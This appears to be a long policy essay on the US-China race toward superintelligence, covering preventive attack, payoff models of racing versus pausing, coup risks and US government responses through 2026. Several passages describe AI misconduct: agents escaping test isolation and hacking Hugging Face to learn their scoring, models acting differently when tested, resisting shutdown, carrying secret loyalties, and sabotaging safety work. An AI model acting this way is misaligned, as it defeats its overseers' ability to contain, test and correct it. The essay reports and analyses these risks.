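Researchers disagree widely about the risk of war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a study by RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and co-authors at the low end.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of that study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways in which pressure for prevention could lead to war, and judge war to be unlikely in absolute terms. War looks more likely if a state that already has AGI is trying to keep its monopoly than if a state without AGI is trying to prevent one. One plausible reason is that the state with AGI may expect to win with few losses, whereas the state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent to prevent something that may never happen.

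This finding means the leader might attack a rival. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Its report also discusses strikes on Chinese data centres as an extreme option. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but this is a limited precedent for striking China, because neither of those countries has nuclear weapons and Iran was already in conflict with the United States.

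The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out the variables that create pressure for an attack, and leaders' beliefs about AI are among the most important. Clark (2025) concludes from this in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that people who work on AI policy have two unattractive options. They can explain to governments how powerful AI may become, which could make war more likely, or say little and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. He notes that most people would immediately reject the second option, but he does not think the case against it is conclusive. Publishing forecasts of a decisive American lead could also make war more likely, since Chinese officials can read them too.

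### Taiwan

China could damage American AI without attacking the United States, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies depend on. A blockade, an invasion or strikes on the island's factories could stop the supply. China would lose less than America, since export controls already keep it from buying many of these chips.

The effect of losing new chip deliveries would depend on how close AI was to automating research. American companies would keep the chips they already had, which by RAND's 2025 estimate provide about ten times China's computing power. The loss would come too late to stop automation that was months away, but it could be severe if automation was still several years away. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so nearly all the chips for a run three years from now have yet to be made.

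Attacking Taiwan would also risk war with the United States, which China would be trying to avoid by not striking American soil. China has its own reasons for wanting the island, and could move sooner if it believed AI was about to shift the balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home to protect itself against such an attack. This would secure the coalition's supply, but it would also take away one of China's ways of slowing a bid for monopoly, and so might make the coalition look more threatening.

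### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

A rival has less reason to attack if it believes the leader will leave it alone. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make a believable promise to do so. They point out that a rival fears for its survival only if it accepts three claims: that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use that advantage to destroy the rival's government.

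As a hypothetical example, if Chinese leaders gave each of the three claims a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would put the danger at 12.5%. If American promises cut the last probability to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%, which might be too low to justify a war. Reassurance can therefore help without being fully convincing. It may not need to last forever either, since a rival might expect to catch up later.

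The simplest way for a government to commit to restraint is to promise it publicly, since breaking the promise would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had a decisive advantage, then break its word, since world domination would be worth far more to it than its reputation. And a sincere government could lose an election or change its mind. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the voters themselves gained.

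Patell and Guest therefore also consider ways to make the promise hard to break, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They admit that a commitment would be hard to make believable if everyone knew that America was certain to get the new capabilities. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM against its critics in 2025, wrote that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Some RAND researchers, including Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, prefer to combine reassurance with better protection, as in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

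### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the beliefs that justify a race also make it self-defeating. A government has a strong reason to race if it thinks superintelligence will give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believes this too has a strong reason to attack before it loses. The high stakes also tempt both sides to neglect safety, which makes it more likely that neither will control what it builds. If superintelligence would not be decisive, an attack is less likely, but coming second would also matter much less, so governments would have little reason to accept the dangers of a race.

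The argument is strongest when both governments hold the same beliefs. If Washington expected a decisive advantage and Beijing did not, the United States could race with less fear of provoking an attack. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might gain such an advantage because China fails to understand what is happening. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and see no moment of great disadvantage approaching. An intelligence explosion might change their minds, but perhaps too late for China to act.

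Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that faster AGI development could make the world more stable by making the strategic situation clearer. Even if she is wrong, a government that thought defeat would be catastrophic might race despite the danger of war. Whether restraint is the better choice depends on how bad defeat would be compared with a disaster, and on what the other side does.

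### When mutual restraint is stable

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces to RAND's work in the 1950s. In the dilemma, two captured criminals can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather pause if the other does and races only because it fears the other will not pause.

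*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or to pause and concentrate on safety. A country that pauses can still develop superintelligence, but more slowly and, by assumption, with no risk of losing control. A racing country moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally.

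A safe win is worth 1 and, in the winner-takes-all case, a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C, so at C = 4 it is four times as bad as a safe win is good. If the countries start level and make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time under the paper's assumption that the more capable side usually wins.

The table gives one country's payoff for each pair of choices, calculated from the paper's formulas. At C = 1, for example, a country that races while its rival pauses can expect a payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57.

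| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

With C at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

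When C is below about 1.6, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, for example at 4, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint is then stable once both sides trust each other to pause, but a race is also stable. Above about 8.9, for example at 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

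Those boundaries depend heavily on the other inputs. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, they would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Believing that the winner takes everything therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, as critics of talk about supremacy have warned. If winning depended more on luck (the paper's σ were 0.2 instead of 0.1), the boundaries would be about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners would help less. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the prisoner's dilemma would last until C reached 2.9, even though the model also assumes that a less reckless race is slower.

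An unequal start makes restraint harder for the follower. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader would match a pause once C passed about 0.4, but the follower would do so only above 2.8, because racing while the leader paused could turn its likely defeat into a likely victory.

The model includes neither sabotage nor cheating. At C = 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth only 0.07 more than a mutual pause, so a believable threat of sabotage that reduced the value of racing by slightly more than that would make the pause stable. Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM to work in roughly this way. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because neither side could verify the other's compliance, but a threat of sabotage would have the same weakness if rivals could not see who was racing.

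Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the United States and China the option of sabotage from the start and reaches a gloomier result. In its one-round game, both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. The possibility of AGI-enabled wonder weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse, as does playing the game repeatedly. Repetition often helps cooperation because players can punish cheating later, but a player that expects to win outright has little reason to fear that punishment. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's analysis only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

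In both models, restraint therefore depends on a shared danger large enough to outweigh the prize. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger that way. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures; the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year; and opinion polls. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows that concern has spread among scientists and the public, but signing a declaration is easy for a government and does not show how it would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

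A mutual pause would hold only if both governments were worried enough. If one acted as though C were 4 and the other as though it were 1, the less worried country would race whatever the other did. The more worried one would then race too, because its expected payoff would be −0.18 from racing and −0.31 from pausing alone.

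## Who would hold the power if one side won

A coalition that gained the military or economic lead it wanted, despite its rivals' efforts to stop it, would consist of companies, government agencies, politicians and allied states that want different things, and its AI might not obey any of them. Scenarios often describe such a coalition as if it were one person giving orders to an obedient machine.

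### Losing control of the AI

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries two risks familiar from earlier arms races, being overtaken and starting a war. It also carries a new risk that people may lose control of the AI, in which case neither side wins.

The new risk comes from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for behaviour that looks like what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers see what a system does without knowing why. Testing doesn't fully solve this, because the best models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. A system with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position to that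 of ants whose nest is in the way of a hydroelectric project. People also couldn't count on switching the system off, since it would have a reason to resist anything that interfered with its goals.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI threatens humanity's survival or that it doesn't.

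According to Rendall and colleagues, racing makes the problem worse by taking time, money and staff away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. A race with many entrants also faces what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, because a single project can put a dangerous system into use however careful the others are. If ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging such a system safe to use, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65%.

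### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. In its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules to earn rewards.

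The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A larger American lead over China would not have helped, since the attack came from an American laboratory.

The incident is weak evidence that AI will try to take over the world. The agents were in a hacking test, so they were more likely to hack than in ordinary use. They apparently wanted information about their scores, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened. But the incident shows that many copies of a model can cooperate in breaking rules, and that a developer's attempt to isolate them can fail without the developer noticing. A week's delay would matter far more during an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, where a year's worth of algorithmic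 progress can happen in a week.

### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner sees the danger as a reason to race, because the two-year lead he wants would leave time for a six-month pause. Automated research could fit years of ordinary safety work into those months. But the AI doing this work might be the system whose goals are in doubt, and if misaligned, it could sabotage the work.

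The leader would also have to be willing to pause. Suppose a six-month pause would cut the overall chance of losing control from 15% to 5%, but raise the chance of a rival taking the lead and winning from 5% to 25%. The first risk falls by 10 percentage points and the second rises by 20, so pausing makes sense only if the leader thinks losing control would be more than twice as bad as losing to the rival. Some leaders may not think so. Hendrycks and colleagues, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

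In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) would limit this kind of trade-off. Cibralic argues that leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. On this view, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should rule out some strategies, and leaders may put their own country first only when choosing among the rest. A government could accept this principle and still disagree with its scientists about how large the risk is.

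A bigger lead might not make a pause more likely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a government that has justified its AI programme as necessary to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down, however far ahead it is. It is also tempting to use the time a lead provides for other things, such as turning better AI into weapons or exports. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, the democracies use their lead as "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but the lead is still growing, so they have not given up any of it by slowing down. They could still do a lot of safety work without pausing, especially if AI helped.

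There is some evidence that companies will pause. OpenAI interrupted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is a significant delay for a company whose closest American rivals may be less than two months behind. But Aschenbrenner has a six-month pause in mind, and in his scenario the leader has to stop before anything goes visibly wrong, whereas OpenAI was responding to an attack that had already happened.

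Rendall and colleagues prefer that countries share what they learn about alignment, which doesn't require any of them to have a lead. Each has a reason to share because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share, because a technique that makes AI more reliable can also make it more useful to a rival's army.

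### How a few people could take over

Solving alignment would make a different danger worse, because an AI that did exactly what its operators wanted would also obey an operator who wanted to become a dictator. Rendall and colleagues make this point in reply to Aschenbrenner, who fears that superintelligence could allow totalitarian rule to last indefinitely. They argue that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

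Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with AI systems loyal to one person.

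The head of an AI project could also secretly have its models trained to serve him or her while appearing to serve their users. If the army then bought robots that ran on these models, the robots could pass every security test and still take part in a coup later. Once AI did most AI research, a model with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into its successors, so the conspirators might have to tamper with only one generation.

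A small group could also gain power just by keeping the best AI to itself. It could use the AI to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computer networks. A project that withholds its best systems is ahead of its own country's courts, legislature and newspapers as well as China. If research moved ten times as fast as before, officials who had a new model two months before anyone else would be the equivalent of 20 months ahead of the people who should be supervising them.

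The plotters might not stay in charge for long, though. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily have people oversee it at the same time.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that companies design rules that stop AI from helping with a coup and enforce them even against their own executives. Companies should also audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI and oversee the leading projects more closely. They should also buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not affect the whole army.

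Buying from several suppliers is probably the easiest of these measures to check from outside. Auditing for secret loyalties is much harder because, as in testing for misalignment, a model may behave well only while people are examining it. A rule against helping with coups sometimes requires the AI to disobey its owners, who may be able to retrain it if they dislike the rule. The safeguards also conflict with the race, because the secrecy that helps keep a project's methods from China makes it harder for legislators and rival companies to notice an abuse of power.

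Unless limits on its power were already in place, the winner would decide how much power to give up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if an intelligence explosion were fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened to the rest of the world. The project might publish its models or hand the weights to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to.

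### One national project or several companies

Some plans, including the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would merge America's AI projects or put most of their compute under one organization's control. The main attraction is that a single project could slow down without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

Forethought compares a single project with several competing ones and finds that many of the apparent benefits of merging are uncertain.

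| | One national project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Much less, though teams inside the project may still compete | More, unless regulation limits it |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could widen the lead, but China may respond by speeding up | Each project has less compute, but China has less cause for alarm |
| Theft of model weights | Stronger security, but more determined attackers | More systems to protect, though the government could help |
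| Checks on power | Few independent experts who could expose abuses | Competitors can examine one another's systems |
| Access for everyone else | Depends on rules the project could later abandon | Companies compete to sell their models |

Merging US AI projects into one might not widen the lead over China. Pooling compute would speed up research, but a national project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies. China might also respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A merger would not necessarily make the model weights more secure either. A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target and might be attacked before its defences were ready.

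Competition between companies can also help safety, because it gives them a reason to look for flaws in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. But customers can reward a safer model only if they can tell it is safer, and they can't easily detect a hidden loyalty or a misaligned goal.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. A single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several projects could, because there is only one president. Its designers could add checks and balances, or let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a national project would offer access only as a matter of policy, whereas competing companies have to offer it to survive. Forethought asks what would stop the project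 from ignoring its own rules once it had enormous power.

This conclusion depends on how one ranks the dangers. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest threat might accept more concentrated power in return for a project that could stop development. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against letting a single project develop advanced AI first, concedes that having many projects may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. Regulation could provide some of the same benefit without a merger if it made all the American companies slow down together. The government would need the power to inspect their internal systems, because the most dangerous models might never go on sale.

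### What allies could secure

Even if the leading state stayed democratic, only its own voters could remove its leaders. Citizens of allied countries would have to rely on promises or bargaining power.

At first the allies would have plenty of bargaining power. Anthropic credits today's most advanced chips to companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment would require allied cooperation. But in its first scenario for 2028, all the frontier laboratories are American. Anthropic proposes no binding terms for dividing the gains, and does not say whether allies would have a vote on how the United States used its most powerful systems. In *AI 2027*, America's closest intelligence partners get only limited access, after the intelligence explosion has begun.

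A supplier's bargaining power would fall as the explosion approached, because stopping deliveries would have less time to slow the leader. Losing Taiwan's chips would matter less for the same reason. If the leader's stock of chips grows fourfold a year, a supplier that stopped all deliveries for a year would leave it with a quarter of the compute it had planned. In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.6, AI researchers running on those chips would improve algorithms at 44% of the planned speed. If the leader needed only three more months to reach superintelligence, it would still have 71% of its planned compute by the end, and research would run at 81% of the planned speed. A country that supplied chipmaking machines would have even less bargaining power, because factories could keep using the machines they had, at least until they needed servicing.

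Partners would therefore do best to bargain early. They could ask for a share of the profits, for access to new models as soon as American users get them, or for a say in military use. A share of the profits may be the easiest to get, because in an economy that doubles every year, giving away 10% of output would set the leader back by less than two months of growth. But even a generously paid ally would depend on the leader's goodwill to keep the payments coming if it had no advanced AI of its own.

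Such promises can fail, as they did with the atomic bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb, and each promised not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. According to doc.surf's *Quebec Agreement*, a further understanding in September 1944 extended their cooperation beyond the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended technical cooperation. Most members of Congress didn't know about the secret wartime promises. An arrangement in 1948 restored only limited sharing of information, and Britain gave up its right to be consulted on the bomb's use. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, six years after the McMahon Act. An ally that lost access to AI during an intelligence explosion might not have that long to catch up.

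Aschenbrenner nevertheless takes the Quebec Agreement as a model for his coalition of democracies. A public treaty ratified by the Senate would be a stronger commitment than a secret understanding between two leaders, but the United States could still withdraw once it no longer needed foreign chips.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a more physical safeguard: spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties. An ally with a large share of the coalition's data centres on its soil could threaten to switch them off, even late in the explosion. The coalition's leader would have reasons to refuse this arrangement, since data centres abroad give spies more places to attack and make part of its research dependent on foreign governments. The paper argues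 that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, while it is still unclear who will win and everyone has some reason to insure against losing.

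## How the United States government has received the scenarios

In most of the scenarios the United States is ahead, so its government would have to decide, while the outcome was still open, whether to race, merge the country's laboratories or share power with allies. American officials often sound as though they have accepted the scenarios, but many of their statements would make sense even if they had not. A government can treat AI as important to national power, as it treats oil or electricity, without thinking that it is in a race. It can also compete with China over AI for decades without expecting an intelligence explosion to settle the contest.

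A government's policies give some indication of whether it expects an intelligence explosion or a long commercial and military rivalry. If it expected an explosion, it would watch closely for the moment when AI takes over AI research, and it would guard algorithms and model weights because a few months might decide the outcome. If it expected a long rivalry, it would care more about power stations, exports and how many countries use its products.

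### Biden's officials and the call for a Manhattan Project

The Biden administration seems to have come closest to accepting the whole argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, policy circles in Washington came to accept several of its claims after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China. But the first large set of chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, and a government worried only about ordinary military uses of AI might have imposed them too.

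The most explicit official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. MeriTalk quotes it as also saying that such systems would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The commission wanted Congress to offer AI companies long-term contracts and the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies.

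Jacob Helberg, a commission member who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. History supports him, but the same argument would justify investing in almost any important technology. It doesn't show that AGI would be decisive, or that a government programme would reach it sooner than private companies. Critics also objected that the commission had little evidence of a Chinese crash programme. The first Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one.

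### A race for market share

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration still described a race with China, but mostly as one that the country with the largest AI industry would win.

Vice President JD Vance is a partial exception. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI. He had evidently thought about both losing control of AI and losing the race to China, but this is weak evidence that he expected the scenario to come true. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that by September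 2026 Vance was praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Its introduction argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Most of the plan's proposals follow from that argument. The White House wanted to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also wanted to test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into how AI systems work. A government could want all of this whether or not it expected AI to start improving itself.

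In August 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, wrote on X that "doomer" predictions had been wrong to assume a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance, and companies kept overtaking one another.

Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, as the *AI 2027* group later found. But the group did not expect AI-driven research to separate the leader from the rest until 2027, so a close race in 2025 could not refute its forecast. His argument also makes it harder to say what winning would mean, because being ahead in any given year will decide little if the leading companies keep overtaking one another.

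In November 2025 the administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison for a different purpose, a science programme called the Genesis Mission. Trump's executive order launching the programme described a national effort of similar urgency and ambition. It told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models and automating experiments. The department said it aimed to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. That target is far below the century of progress in a decade that Aschenbrenner expects.

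### What Congress has heard

Congress has heard both the narrow and the sweeping versions of the argument. In March 2025, Mitre testified about wonder weapons, meaning sudden, decisive inventions. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, was more practical. He told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap, and that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

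A senator could accept Chhabra's advice without believing in an intelligence explosion. The three chip bills that lawmakers were adding to the annual defence bill in December 2026 likewise make sense in any long rivalry with China. This helps explain how people who disagree about the future of AI can support the same controls. It also means that a legislator's vote for the bills is weak evidence of which future they expect.

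### Amodei asks for a slower race

In January 2025, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration in the *Wall Street Journal* to secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. He wrote the article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) shifted emphasis, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

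His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. His second reason was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one behind that attack, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

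Amodei's claim about self-improvement is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback loop was still too weak, on average, to sustain itself, because AI can speed up research considerably before the loop becomes self-sustaining. But Amodei, who can see a leading laboratory's internal data, has brought the scenarios' main premise into American politics as a description of the present.

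Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to employees', as banks sometimes do with regulators. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law might otherwise prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

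The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the plan's slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that echoes the Biden administration. Amodei also repeated Anthropic's earlier requests on chips and distillation.

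That condition limits how much time the plan could gain. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. In May, his company had estimated the American lead at several months or more. If the lead were eight months and American companies delayed by a year while China kept its pace, the American companies would end up four months behind. China might also slow down a little, since some of its progress comes from copying American models. But to gain two years, the United States would probably need either Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead.

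Milder safety measures would reduce the American lead far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the rules safety campaigners request would reduce it by perhaps 1% to 2%. A 2% loss would leave a 9.8-fold advantage. The estimate is rough and does not cover a delay as long as the one Amodei hoped for, but it suggests that officials cannot use competition with China to dismiss every safety rule.

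Amodei also said that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring about military domination. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei's warning about the Hugging Face agents strengthens that last question.

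### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but Trump did not. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about what he called a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* quotes his conclusion, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that in spoken remarks he accepted the need for some regulation, but said that negative forces were bringing up things that would not happen.

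Trump's slogan implies that the stakes are enormous, but it gives no mechanism. He could mean that the winner of an intelligence explosion will dominate the world, or that the country with the most successful AI industry will be richer and better armed. He dismisses critics' warnings, which suggests the second reading, since most forecasts of an explosion include loss of control.

Trump and Amodei disagreed about speed, but both wanted to keep China behind, and Amodei favored stricter controls on chips. Trump had already allowed sales of H200s to China and, according to NDTV, had avoided tougher action on smuggling and distillation. Beijing could respond to such action by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need. A president convinced that the next two years would decide the balance of world power might accept that risk, so Trump's caution suggests that he saw AI as one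 important interest among several.

### A new name for AI

The administration's choice of words now makes it harder to tell what it believes. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's image. It cites a poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

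The order applies the new term to everything that American law already calls AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives the legal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so a spam filter would qualify. When Trump promises that America will lead the world in Super Intelligence, he is not necessarily predicting a machine far cleverer than people. The order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. A narrower one could bring the official term closer to what researchers mean by it.

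### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that these controls worked, and an independent board committee would oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point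 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage that leaves open the possibility of making the promises law later.

In the accord, the White House accepted, at least on paper, that AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not intend. The accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, although visiting auditors would see less than evaluators who work inside the company every day. None of its commitments limits how fast companies improve their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

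### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is about the start of February 2027. The group will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

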